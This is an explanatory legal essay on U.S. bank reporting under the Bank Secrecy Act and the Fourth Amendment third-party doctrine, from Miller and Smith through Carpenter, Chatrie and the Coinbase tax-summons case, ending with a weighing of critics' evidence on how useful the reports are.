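# Privacy and Fourth Amendment objections to bank reporting and the third-party doctrine

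## What must banks report to the government, and why is no warrant needed?

The Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has expanded several times since, requires American banks to identify their customers, keep records of their transactions, and report some of that information to the federal government. The name refers to the secrecy of foreign banks, which some Americans used to hide money. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, a Treasury Department bureau that shares them with investigators. No judge approves a report beforehand. Critics object under the Fourth Amendment that this amounts to searching the affairs of people who are not suspected of anything.

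### The Fourth Amendment and the Katz test

The Fourth Amendment forbids the government to search or seize people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" without good reason. A second clause allows a judge to issue a warrant only on "probable cause", backed by a sworn statement, and requires the warrant to describe the place to search and the things to seize.

A subpoena is much weaker than a warrant. It orders someone to hand over records, and a prosecutor or agency can often issue it without asking a judge. The records need only be relevant to a lawful inquiry, and the demand must not be too vague or broad. The recipient can contest a subpoena in court before complying, whereas officers with a warrant simply take what it describes. This protects the recipient, but when the government wants a customer's bank records, the recipient is usually the bank, which has less reason to fight than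 the customer does.

This matters only if the government's conduct counts as a search. For decades the courts looked mainly for a physical trespass, but the U.S. Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Katz v. US* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles, from which Katz was passing on gambling information. The Court held that this was a search, even though nobody had entered the booth. The agents had listened only while Katz was using the phone, but the Court found that insufficient because they had set this limit themselves instead of having a judge set it in advance.

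Justice Harlan's separate opinion set out the test that courts now mainly use, the reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. The majority wrote that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" gets no protection. Nine years later, the government won a case about bank records partly because of that statement.

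### What a bank collects and what it sends

The Bank Secrecy Act first affects customers when they open an account. Rules under the 1970 law required banks to record each account holder's identity and taxpayer number. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, passed after the September 11 attacks, added a requirement to verify identity systematically. Banks now collect each customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check them, typically against a passport or driver's license. These are the best-known know-your-customer rules. The 2001 law also required financial firms more generally to run anti-money-laundering programs.

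The requirement that banks keep records also dates from 1970. The Treasury at first told banks to copy every check drawn on them, then exempted checks of $100 or less, which an official estimated would spare about 90 percent of personal checks. The threshold for keeping records of funds transfers is now $3,000. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve planned to cut it to $250 for some cross-border transfers but withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Most of these records stay at the bank until the government asks for them through a subpoena or other legal process.

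Banks send reports to the government without waiting for a request. The currency transaction report dates to the 1970 Act, though Treasury rules from the 1940s already called for reports of some cash dealings of $10,000. Under *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's continually updated online text of federal regulations, a bank must report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment involving more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing.

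Banks need not file this report for many large users of cash. The eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* exempts other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges and most of their majority-owned subsidiaries. A bank may also exempt an ordinary business that often makes large cash transactions, usually after two months as a customer, but not one that mainly sells cars, practices law or medicine, or runs a pawnshop. Individuals depositing personal money have no comparable exemption.

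The suspicious activity report is the newer and more intrusive of the two. The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 gave the Treasury power to require it, barred banks from telling the customer, and shielded banks from lawsuits over the reports. The Treasury imposed a general reporting duty on banks in 1996 through FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions*. Before that, banks sent criminal referrals to their regulators under several separate rules.

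The present rule, in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that total at least $5,000. The bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer, if it looks into the facts and finds no reasonable explanation. That last ground needs no particular crime in view. Below $5,000 the bank may report voluntarily. (The Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).)

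The bank has 30 days from first noticing the facts to file its report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must telephone the authorities immediately about a matter such as an ongoing laundering scheme. It may not reveal that a report exists, and if someone subpoenas the report in a lawsuit, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. It must keep its supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN or any federal, state or local law enforcement agency on request.

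### One deposit of $12,000

Suppose a schoolteacher sells a truck to a neighbor for $12,000 in cash and takes the money to the bank. The teller checks her identification, and the bank files a currency transaction report with her name, address, occupation and Social Security number, the amount and nature of the transaction, and whether she was acting for someone else. Under the eCFR's *Filing of reports*, the bank has 15 days to file. The teacher may well learn of the report, since nothing stops the bank from mentioning it.

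Splitting a $12,000 cash deposit between two branches on the same day would not avoid a report, because a bank must add together the cash deposits it knows one person has made that day. Depositing half now and half next week to stay under the reporting limit is a federal crime called structuring, which Congress created in 1986. It is a crime even if the money is lawful. It is also grounds for a suspicious activity report, because the deposits total more than $5,000 and are designed to evade the rules.

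Even a single, honest deposit of the full $12,000 can lead to a second report. If the teacher's account has only ever held her salary, the bank may find so much cash unusual. A bill of sale for the truck would probably explain it. If the bank never sees one and knows of no other reasonable explanation, it has to file a report, and this time the teacher will not find out. She also could not successfully sue the bank for reporting her. No judge is involved at any point, nor even a prosecutor with a subpoena.

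### California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974)

A bank, a bankers' association, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Act in court within two years of its passage. The ACLU sued both as a depositor and on behalf of its members. A three-judge federal court in California upheld the record-keeping rules and the reports on foreign transactions but struck down domestic reporting. The court read the statute as allowing the Treasury to demand details of virtually every domestic transaction.

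The U.S. Supreme Court, in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974), reversed that last part by six votes to three and upheld the whole system. On record-keeping, the plaintiffs had argued that a bank compelled to copy checks acts as a government agent and so "seizes" its customers' papers. Justice Rehnquist answered that the bank was itself a party to the transactions, and that the government could see the records only through existing legal process. On the domestic cash reports, he considered the regulations in force rather than everything the statute might allow. He concluded that the regulations did not violate the banks' rights, because they covered only unusually large cash transactions, required limited information and served a legitimate inquiry.

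The Court decided less about customers' rights than is often assumed. None of the depositors had claimed, as the teacher with $12,000 could, to have made a cash transaction above $10,000. They therefore lacked standing, the personal stake a court requires before it will hear a claim, and the Court did not decide whether the reports violated their Fourth Amendment rights. In a footnote, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices added that they did not mean to imply that such claims would succeed if someone with standing brought them. The Court also left open whether customers were entitled to notice of a report, and it dismissed as premature or speculative the ACLU's fear that its donors would be exposed.

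The six-justice majority included Justices Powell and Blackmun, and there would have been no majority without the two of them. Powell, joined by Blackmun, accepted the regulations as they stood but warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that the potential for abuse was acute where officials could obtain this information without going to a judge.

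Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the government had already gone too far. "In a sense a person is defined by the checks he writes," he wrote, because they reveal his doctors, lawyers, creditors, political allies and church. He argued that if usefulness to investigators were reason enough, the government could also demand reports from bookstores, hardware stores and drugstores. Justice Marshall objected to treating the collection of records separately from their later use. He predicted that customers would be too early if they complained when the bank made the copies, and too late if they complained when the government came for them.

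### United States v. Miller (1976)

Two years later that prediction came true for Mitch Miller of Georgia. In December 1972 a deputy sheriff stopped a truck carrying distillery equipment and two of Miller's alleged associates. The next month firefighters at a warehouse that Miller rented found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Federal agents then gave the presidents of two banks grand jury subpoenas for all of Miller's account records since October. A court clerk had issued the subpoenas blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. Without telling Miller, the banks let the agents view microfilm and copy checks, deposit slips and statements. Prosecutors used some of the checks at trial.

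An appeals court held that the subpoenas were defective and that Miller's rights had been violated. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *United States v. Miller* (1976). It held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they were the banks' business records and not his private papers, so it did not need to decide whether the subpoenas were defective. Powell, now writing for the majority, gave two further reasons. First, the checks and slips held only information that Miller had willingly given to the banks and that their employees saw in the ordinary course of business. Second, someone who reveals his affairs to another person takes the risk that this person will pass them on to the government, even if he spoke in confidence.

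Powell drew the idea of assumed risk from cases about informers and undercover agents, in which a suspect had chosen to trust the wrong person. Justice Brennan's dissent challenged the weak point in this comparison, which is whether bank customers have a similar choice. Quoting a California ruling on similar facts, Brennan argued that giving information to a bank is "not entirely volitional", since nobody can take part in modern economic life without an account, and that the records taken together amount to "a virtual current biography". The majority shows that Miller gave the bank the information but never really addresses whether Miller had much choice.

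### Smith v. Maryland (1979) and the limits of the doctrine

The U.S. Supreme Court soon applied the same reasoning outside banking, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A woman in Baltimore was robbed and then received threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant, they asked the telephone company to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a line, and it showed a call from Smith's home to the victim. The Court held by five votes to three that this was not a search. It reasoned that callers know they give the numbers to the company, and that a person has no legitimate expectation of privacy in information voluntarily handed to others. This general rule is called the third-party doctrine. Two later decisions, *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie* (2026), have narrowed it.

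The Court distinguished *Katz* on the ground that a pen register could not record a conversation, or even show whether anyone had answered the phone. The words spoken on a call therefore remained protected but the number dialed was not, although both pass through the company's equipment. Lawyers now call this the distinction between content and non-content records. Justice Stewart doubted that the distinction was so clear, since a list of the numbers someone calls can reveal intimate details of that person's life. Marshall added that if risk alone determined what was protected, the government could narrow the Fourth Amendment by announcing that it would listen in. The majority conceded in a footnote that such an announcement could not settle what the Constitution protects, but did not explain why Smith's case was different.

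### One suspect's records, or everyone's?

*Miller* held that investigators may subpoena a particular suspect's bank records without violating that suspect's Fourth Amendment rights. It did not decide whether the government may order a bank to report on all its customers, suspected or not, though people often cite it as if it had approved the whole reporting system.

The government can still rely heavily on the reasoning in *Miller*. If a customer has no protected interest in what the bank knows, reporting it invades no such interest, and it should make no difference whether the bank reports on one customer or a million. The opinion even says that the result would be the same if the banks had acted purely as government agents. But Powell added a footnote, quoting his own warning from *Shultz*, to say that the case involved narrowly directed subpoenas and not a wide-ranging inquiry left to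 officials' discretion. A bank with a legal duty to report also differs from an informer, who chooses to talk. On the reasoning of the 1970s the government probably wins this argument, but the Court left itself room to decide otherwise.

The Supreme Court appears never to have ruled on whether suspicious activity reports comply with the Fourth Amendment. It decided *Shultz* and *Miller* before the 1996 rule existed. *Shultz* is also not a close precedent, because the cash reports it upheld applied above a fixed amount and contained a few standard facts, while a suspicious activity report contains a bank's judgment about a customer's behavior. Secrecy makes a test case harder to bring. The depositors in 1974 failed because they could not show that the bank had to report their transactions, and a customer today who suspects that a report exists has no ordinary way to prove it.

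### Congress's reply: the Right to Financial Privacy Act

Congress disliked the result in *Miller* and passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records now generally needs the customer's consent, a warrant, a subpoena or summons, or a formal written request. Unless the agency has a warrant, the customer usually gets notice first and has 10 days to challenge the demand in court, or 14 if the notice came by mail. The government need only show that its inquiry is legitimate and the records are relevant, which is a lower standard than probable cause. The Act protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people but not corporations, and it does not bind state or local police.

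The Right to Financial Privacy Act would have done little for Miller himself. The agents in his case used grand jury subpoenas, which are exempt from the Act's notice rules, although the Act generally requires that the records actually go before the grand jury. A larger exception covers any information that a federal law or regulation requires a bank to report, including currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports. In most cases, a federal agent who wants to read the teacher's old statements must serve a subpoena and let her object. But the agent can see the report of her $12,000 transaction, or a suspicious activity report and the documents the bank kept to support it, without a subpoena or her knowledge.

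## How far have Carpenter and Chatrie narrowed the third-party doctrine?

For nearly forty years after *Smith*, customers who objected to the police obtaining a company's records about them usually lost. The Supreme Court changed this in two cases about mobile phones, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In both, it rejected the government's argument that people give up their privacy in their whereabouts by letting a company record them. Neither decision overruled *Miller*, so the government can still obtain bank records without a warrant, though the Court has never fully explained why they deserve less protection than a phone's location.

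### Carpenter v. United States (2018)

Police suspected Timothy Carpenter in a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. Without a warrant, they obtained cell-site location information from his wireless carriers, the time-stamped records made whenever a phone connects to a carrier's network. One carrier was ordered to produce seven days of records, and another handed over 127 days. The records showed Carpenter's position an average of 101 times a day. They located him only to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, but that was enough to place him near the robberies.

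In Carpenter, the Court held by five votes to four that the police had conducted a search, for which they would generally need a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority, and each of the four dissenters wrote separately, according to Lawfare, a legal news site. The Court ruled only that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

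The government had relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, so the Court asked how revealing the records were and whether Carpenter had truly shared them. It found them extremely revealing because people take their phones almost everywhere, including into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carriers also keep these records on every customer, so the police can look up where someone went before they had any reason to suspect him. The Court found that people don't meaningfully choose to give carriers a dossier of their movements, because phones are indispensable to modern life and generate location records without their owners doing anything except switching them on. It called its decision narrow and said that *Miller* and *Smith* still stood.

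### Chatrie v. United States (2026)

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on every phone that was near a crime scene at the relevant time. The warrant went to Google and covered the area within 150 meters of the credit union, which included a church.

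Google first gave the police anonymous location data for the 19 users whose phones had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police then chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, both inside and outside the circle. Finally, the police chose three people, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. No judge reviewed either choice. According to Justice Jackson's separate opinion, the police had at first wanted the further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

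The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. It could locate a phone to within about 20 meters and estimate which floor of a building it was on.

The Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five that included Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan found that everything that mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. She added that users had more reason to regard these records as their own, since they could consult and edit them like a journal. She compared them to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers.

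The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal little about anyone's life. Kagan replied that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer, and that whether something is a search cannot depend on what the police find. The agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Her most persuasive point is that Google held a full record, from which the police could pick the two hours they wanted after the event. An officer who follows someone for two hours has to decide beforehand whom to follow and when.

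The government also argued that Location History users had volunteered their data, since the service was off by default and only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan pointed out that Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would track them. The government's lawyer had said at the hearing that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent had signed up. Kagan rejected counting users because a person's rights would then depend on how popular a feature was. Almost everything people do on a phone, from sending an email to saving a photograph, involves a similar choice, and in Kagan's view people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

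The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, to determine whether the warrant rested on probable cause at each step and described each step specifically enough. Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed.

Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from the decision. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence will remain admissible because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google has stored Location History on users' devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The decision still matters for the many other apps that collect locations. NC Criminal Law gives the example of the Starbucks app, which may record where customers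 are.

### A month of card payments

Lawyers differ over how much of the third-party doctrine is left. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calls *Chatrie* the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and thinks it dramatically curtails the doctrine. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* takes the more restrained view that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover less and less of modern technology. The restrained view is safer for bank records, because Kagan repeated *Carpenter*'s statement that there is "a world of difference" between a chronicle of someone's movements and the limited information in *Miller*.

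Suppose investigators subpoena records of the 60 card payments the schoolteacher made in a month. Location History would have logged her position about 21,600 times that month, including at home, at friends' houses and everywhere else she spent nothing. Her card records have long gaps by comparison. But a single payment can reveal more than a location, because the record usually identifies the business and shows that she was a customer and not just passing.

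In his *Carpenter* dissent, Justice Kennedy updated Douglas's point in *Shultz*, writing that financial records can now show whether people have visited a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and whether they go to gay or straight bars. Psychiatrists and abortion clinics are also on the list of private destinations that Kagan quoted in *Chatrie*. As the law stands, the police conduct a search if they obtain the phone record of a teacher's trip to a psychiatrist, but not if they obtain the bank's record of her payment for the appointment.

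She also seems to have shared her payments in much the same way that phone users share their locations. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, observed that debit and credit cards might be considered as indispensable as phones. The teacher does have to present her card each time, whereas a phone connects to the network by itself. That was a good distinction before *Chatrie*, but it is weaker now that the Supreme Court has protected data from a service that people had to switch on. The government could still argue that a bank must know about a payment to make it, but a wireless carrier must also know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, and the government lost in *Carpenter*.

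Alito asked the majority why people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location but not in their bank records. He thought the Court should have applied *Miller* to Location History as well. Gorsuch, who voted the other way, asked almost the same question, and the majority never properly answered it. Alito also wondered about location data from a mobile payment service such as Apple Pay. The natural reading of *Chatrie* is that it protects the phone's location but not the name of the store where the customer paid, although the name will often reveal the location.

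History may explain the line better. The Court has said that it wants to preserve the degree of privacy people had before new technology eroded it. In the past, police could not have reconstructed a stranger's movements over the previous week, but banks have long kept records of their customers' dealings, and investigators could demand them. But bank records have changed too. *Miller* concerned checks, deposit slips and statements, while a bank today also records coffees, bus fares and other small purchases that most people in 1976 would have made in cash. As cash disappears, leaving bank records unprotected preserves less of the privacy people used to have.

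### Orin Kerr's defense of the doctrine

The law professor Orin Kerr wrote the best-known defense of the doctrine, *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009), in answer to critics who thought it "not only wrong, but horribly wrong". Kerr argued that the doctrine stops criminals from using other people's services to hide what they would once have had to do in the open. Someone buying supplies for a crime once had to go to a store, where the police could watch him without a warrant. If he can now order and pay from home, and the Fourth Amendment protects the companies' records, the police can no longer see that part of his crime without a warrant. Kerr also valued the doctrine's clarity, because officers can easily apply a rule that depends on who holds the information but often cannot tell how private the information was before it got there. Legislatures can add protection where they think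 people need it, as Congress did for bank customers in 1978.

The argument about hidden crimes works well for a suspect's purchase of a particular item but less well for a month of payments, let alone every customer's payments, because the police could never have collected that much by standing outside stores. The argument from clarity has also lost some force, because officers must now work out whether a record is more like a bank statement or a phone's location. Kagan used a similar argument against the government, saying that neither the police nor phone users could know in advance which apps the government's approach would protect.

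In *Implementing Carpenter* (2018), Kerr suggested limiting *Carpenter* to records that digital technology has made newly available, that people create without a meaningful choice, and that tend to reveal intimate matters. Traditional bank records would not qualify, because digital technology did not make them newly available. Kerr also filed a brief in *Chatrie*, and the majority cited it on how specific a surveillance warrant should be.

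### Can a customer own records that a company holds?

Gorsuch would avoid these difficulties by abandoning both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He would ask whether the government had searched a person's own "papers" or "effects", the terms used in the Fourth Amendment. He takes "effects" to mean almost any personal property. He argues that people still own property they entrust to someone else, just as they still own a car after handing the keys to a valet.

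Chatrie had a good case on this theory. His agreement with Google called the data "your information", and he could review, edit, export or delete it. Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch cited a brief in which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that more than half the states treat digital records and data as personal property. Gorsuch thought the search began when the government compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data, because a private company that the government enlists in this way acts as a government agent.

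Bank records are harder to fit into the theory. The schoolteacher can download her statements, but she cannot edit the bank's copy or order the bank to destroy it, and federal law requires the bank to keep many of its records. *Miller* also treats them as the bank's own business records. She would have a stronger claim to a tax return she stored in an online folder than to the bank's list of her payments. Gorsuch dislikes *Miller* and doubts that most Americans expect no privacy in their bank records, but he has not shown that customers own those records.

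Alito objected more broadly that even if Chatrie owned his Location History files, the police had never received them. Google had used the files to produce a spreadsheet of facts about where people had been, and Alito wrote that nobody owns historical facts. By his analogy, if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, the police could have asked its proofreader whether he was at the credit union. This reasoning would defeat a property claim against a currency transaction report or a suspicious activity report, because the bank writes these reports itself and does not hand over anything the customer wrote.

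The objection is too broad. An officer who reads someone's diary and copies down a single date has searched the diary, even though nobody owns the date. The proofreader also differs from Google, because the police would be asking him what he remembered, not ordering him to search the manuscript. But this reply helps only people who own the underlying record, and bank customers have not yet established that they own their bank records.

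### James Harper and the Coinbase records

Cryptocurrency gave opponents of *Miller* a chance to test it on newer technology. In a student article, *The Privacy Revolution Begins*, Christopher Lloyd (2020) saw a significant possibility that courts would extend *Carpenter* to some Bitcoin data, which would threaten the Bank Secrecy Act's application to Bitcoin. He suggested that Congress keep the reporting of anonymous transactions but require a warrant to identify who made them. The appeals courts have been less receptive.

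The main case arose from a tax investigation involving Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase reported 5.9 million customers by 2017, yet only 800 to 900 Americans a year had reported Bitcoin sales on their electronic tax forms for 2013 to 2015. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asked a court to approve a "John Doe" summons, a demand for records about taxpayers whose names it does not know. After Coinbase resisted, the IRS reduced its demand to 14,355 accounts with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year. A judge then removed some items, including customers' correspondence with Coinbase, but ordered the company to hand over names, addresses, transaction logs and account statements.

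James Harper, a former Coinbase customer who said he had paid his taxes, received a letter from the IRS in 2019 suggesting that he might not have reported his transactions properly. He sued to make the agency delete his records. In *Harper v. Werfel* (2024), a First Circuit panel ruled against him, finding the records directly comparable to those in *Miller*. The judges thought that even several years of financial records revealed daily life in much less detail than phone locations did. They also reasoned that nobody needs a cryptocurrency exchange to take part in modern society, and that Coinbase recorded only transactions its customers had chosen to make.

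Harper made two further arguments that might have distinguished his case. The first was that Bitcoin transactions appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so an agency that learns his pseudonym could trace his past and future transactions. The First Circuit accepted that this could reveal a lot about his finances, but considered the information still financial and therefore covered by *Miller*. Harper also objected that the IRS had collected thousands of people's records at once. The First Circuit replied that this might affect whether a search was reasonable, but not whether Harper himself could expect privacy. That reasoning is in some tension with *Carpenter*, where the fact that carriers kept records on everyone counted against the government in the Supreme Court's analysis.

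He also argued that the records were his property, relying on Gorsuch's dissent in *Carpenter*. The judges answered that he had not identified any law that made the records his. In Coinbase's terms, "your account information" meant information about him, not records he owned.

Harper asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Haungs and colleagues, 2025) replied that the only other appeals court to consider the question had also ruled against an exchange's customer. The Court declined to hear the case in 2025 (Bloomberg News, *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS*). That refusal came before *Chatrie* and does not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

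A similar case today would be somewhat stronger. The First Circuit reasoned partly that Coinbase customers choose to make each transaction, and *Chatrie* gave such choices less weight, at least when made on phones. But lower courts must follow *Miller* until the Supreme Court overrules it, and no leading decision seems to have applied *Chatrie* to financial records by early December 2026.

Even if courts ruled that bank customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy, the government might not need a warrant. Sauer and colleagues argued that the Coinbase summons would have been lawful even if it was a search, because it sought relevant records for a legitimate investigation and did not ask for too much. In *Carpenter* the Court refused to let the police obtain phone locations on such a low standard. However, the general rule it restated in *Chatrie* requires a warrant when officers search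 for evidence of a crime. The government could argue that collecting taxes or supervising banks is a different purpose, for which a summons or a reporting rule is enough.

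## What is the case against bank reporting, and does the evidence support it?

Because lower courts must still follow *Miller*, critics of bank reporting make much of their case to Congress. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, one of the most active critics, testified in May 2026 that the Bank Secrecy Act invades people's privacy "with few results to show for it". Two libertarian law firms, the Institute for Justice and the Pacific Legal Foundation, have sued to block particular reporting rules, with more success than James Harper had against the IRS.

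### Reports on people nobody suspects

Banks and other businesses filed about 28.7 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), these included 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Most of the rest concerned foreign bank accounts. More than four-fifths of the reports required no suspicion. In *Testimony Before the United States House Committee on Financial Services*, Anthony (2026) objected that the Fourth Amendment has no exception for large sums of money. He also cited a Cato survey in which 83 percent of respondents said the government should need a warrant to see their financial records.

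The cash report on the schoolteacher who deposited $12,000 goes into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search without showing a judge any reason to suspect her. The government can reply that a report contains only a few facts and that most people named in one never hear from an investigator. That is probably true of her, but agencies can search her report whether or not they ever contact her.

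Anthony doubts that even suspicious activity reports describe much suspicious activity. Only 0.013 percent of them mention terrorism, and 0.04 percent mention human trafficking. The most common reasons for filing are that the bank could not tell where money came from or that a cash transaction was below $10,000. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bank sees only the money, and a drug dealer's takings would also appear as unexplained cash. The categories describe what bank staff noticed, so they can't show how many of the customers were innocent.

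### Banks as investigators

Critics also object that the law makes private firms investigate their own customers. Flowers Title, a Texas company represented by the Pacific Legal Foundation, argued that a new rule on house sales conscripted title companies as government surveillance agents, according to Texas Scorecard's *Court Strikes Down Federal Rule Mandating Spying on Non-Financed Home Transfers*. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Shultz* that a bank is itself a party to the transactions. That is a reasonable answer for recording a deposit, but it is less convincing for a suspicious activity report, because the bank has to look into the customer's behavior and report its conclusions to the government.

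The penalties also encourage banks to report too much. A bank may face a heavy fine if it overlooks a criminal, but the law protects it from being sued if it reports an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025. These incentives may partly explain why banks and other firms filed half a million more suspicious activity reports in 2025 than in 2022.

### Secret reports and closed accounts

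A customer who never learns of a report cannot correct it. The case for secrecy is that a guilty customer who knew about the report would move the money or destroy evidence. This is a good reason for secrecy during an investigation, but the ban on telling the customer has no time limit.

Anthony argues that the same system leads banks to drop customers who are expensive to monitor, and that some banks have left towns near the Mexican border for this reason. He also describes what happened to Anna Chekhovich, who works in the United States for the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group. She lost her bank account after Russia labeled the group a terrorist organization. American law doesn't require banks to act on Russia's terrorist list, but a cautious bank may find it easier to close the account than to investigate. Such cases are troubling, but we can't tell from a few examples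 how often they occur.

Anthony's evidence of police misuse is weaker. He says officers have used resources "like the FinCEN database" to stalk former partners. The headlines of the news stories he cites mention license-plate cameras, motor-vehicle records and police databases in general, but not FinCEN.

### From tax evasion to immigration

Anthony calls the history of financial surveillance one of "ever-moving goalposts", from tax evasion to drugs, then terrorism, and lately fraud and immigration. FinCEN's priorities for 2025 did include cartels, Iran, fentanyl and fraud. But Congress wrote the law broadly, to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, so using it against a new kind of crime is not necessarily an abuse.

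Using bank reports for immigration enforcement would be a bigger step, because much of that enforcement is not criminal. So far there is little public evidence that they have been used this way. According to the IRS's annual report for 2025, its criminal investigators began helping immigration officers with arrests and deportations in May 2025. These investigators can search bank reports, but that access does not show that they used the reports for immigration work.

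The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, raised a related concern in October 2026 in Maya Al-Ahmad's *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, which discusses a 404 Media investigation of teams at Customs and Border Protection. The teams used financial data to pick out people with unusual finances, and used local police to conceal their own role. In May, a Montana highway patrolman stopped Kyle William Olson, supposedly over a partly hidden license plate, after the border agency had already identified him for investigation. The agency would not say how it obtained the financial data, which may have come from bank reports or from a commercial data broker.

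In *A little-known Patriot Act provision lets the government probe Americans' finances*, National Public Radio's Odette Yousef (2026) reported growing evidence that the government is using its counterterrorism methods at home. This evidence and the border agency's silence make it reasonable to worry that the aims of bank reporting are widening, but they do not establish that investigators are misusing the routine reports.

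### How many investigations do the reports start?

Anthony asked Congress to remember three numbers: $59 billion in yearly compliance costs, 28.7 million reports, and 275 investigations that the reports prompted. The figure of 275 investigations is the most striking of the three and needs the most correction.

The count of 275 in Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) covers only IRS Criminal Investigation, which has about 2,000 agents. Anthony had no total for 2025 and assumed 2,631 investigations, based on earlier years. The IRS opened 2,792. *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (IRS, 2026) reports that 11.7 percent of these, or about 327, began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Anthony appears to have counted only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report.

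The extra 50 or so investigations hardly affect his argument. A bigger problem is that he compares reports available to hundreds of agencies with the investigations of one. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" the reports in 2025, though FinCEN did not say how many of those cases a report had started or even helped. Anthony replies that even if reports had prompted every arrest, the success rate would be only 0.02 percent. But a single case can draw on many reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards, an average of more than 400 per case.

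The investigators prefer to count how often they use the reports. The IRS (2026) announced that its agents had searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, and that almost 89 percent of investigations had a report on the main subject. The second figure means little unless we know how many similar people who are not under investigation also have a report on file. Guy Ficco, who leads the IRS investigators, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right", but by his agency's count, fewer than one in eight investigations started with it.

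Anthony concludes that the reports mostly help once investigators already suspect someone, when they could get a warrant instead. But an investigator may not know which bank to search. A central database solves this problem, but so does a narrower existing power. Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act lets investigators ask financial firms, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In 2025 their requests covered 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses. This power also needs no warrant, but because it begins with a suspect, it could not replace reports that first bring a suspect to investigators' attention.

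The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has less of a stake in the answer than Cato or the investigators. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's online portal to open about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This figure leaves out agencies that download the data into their own systems, where about 96 percent of searches now take place. After adding the available data from those systems, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the decade's cash reports in 2023. These figures don't measure how useful the reports are, since agencies may open some that don't help them, and reports they haven't opened might matter later.

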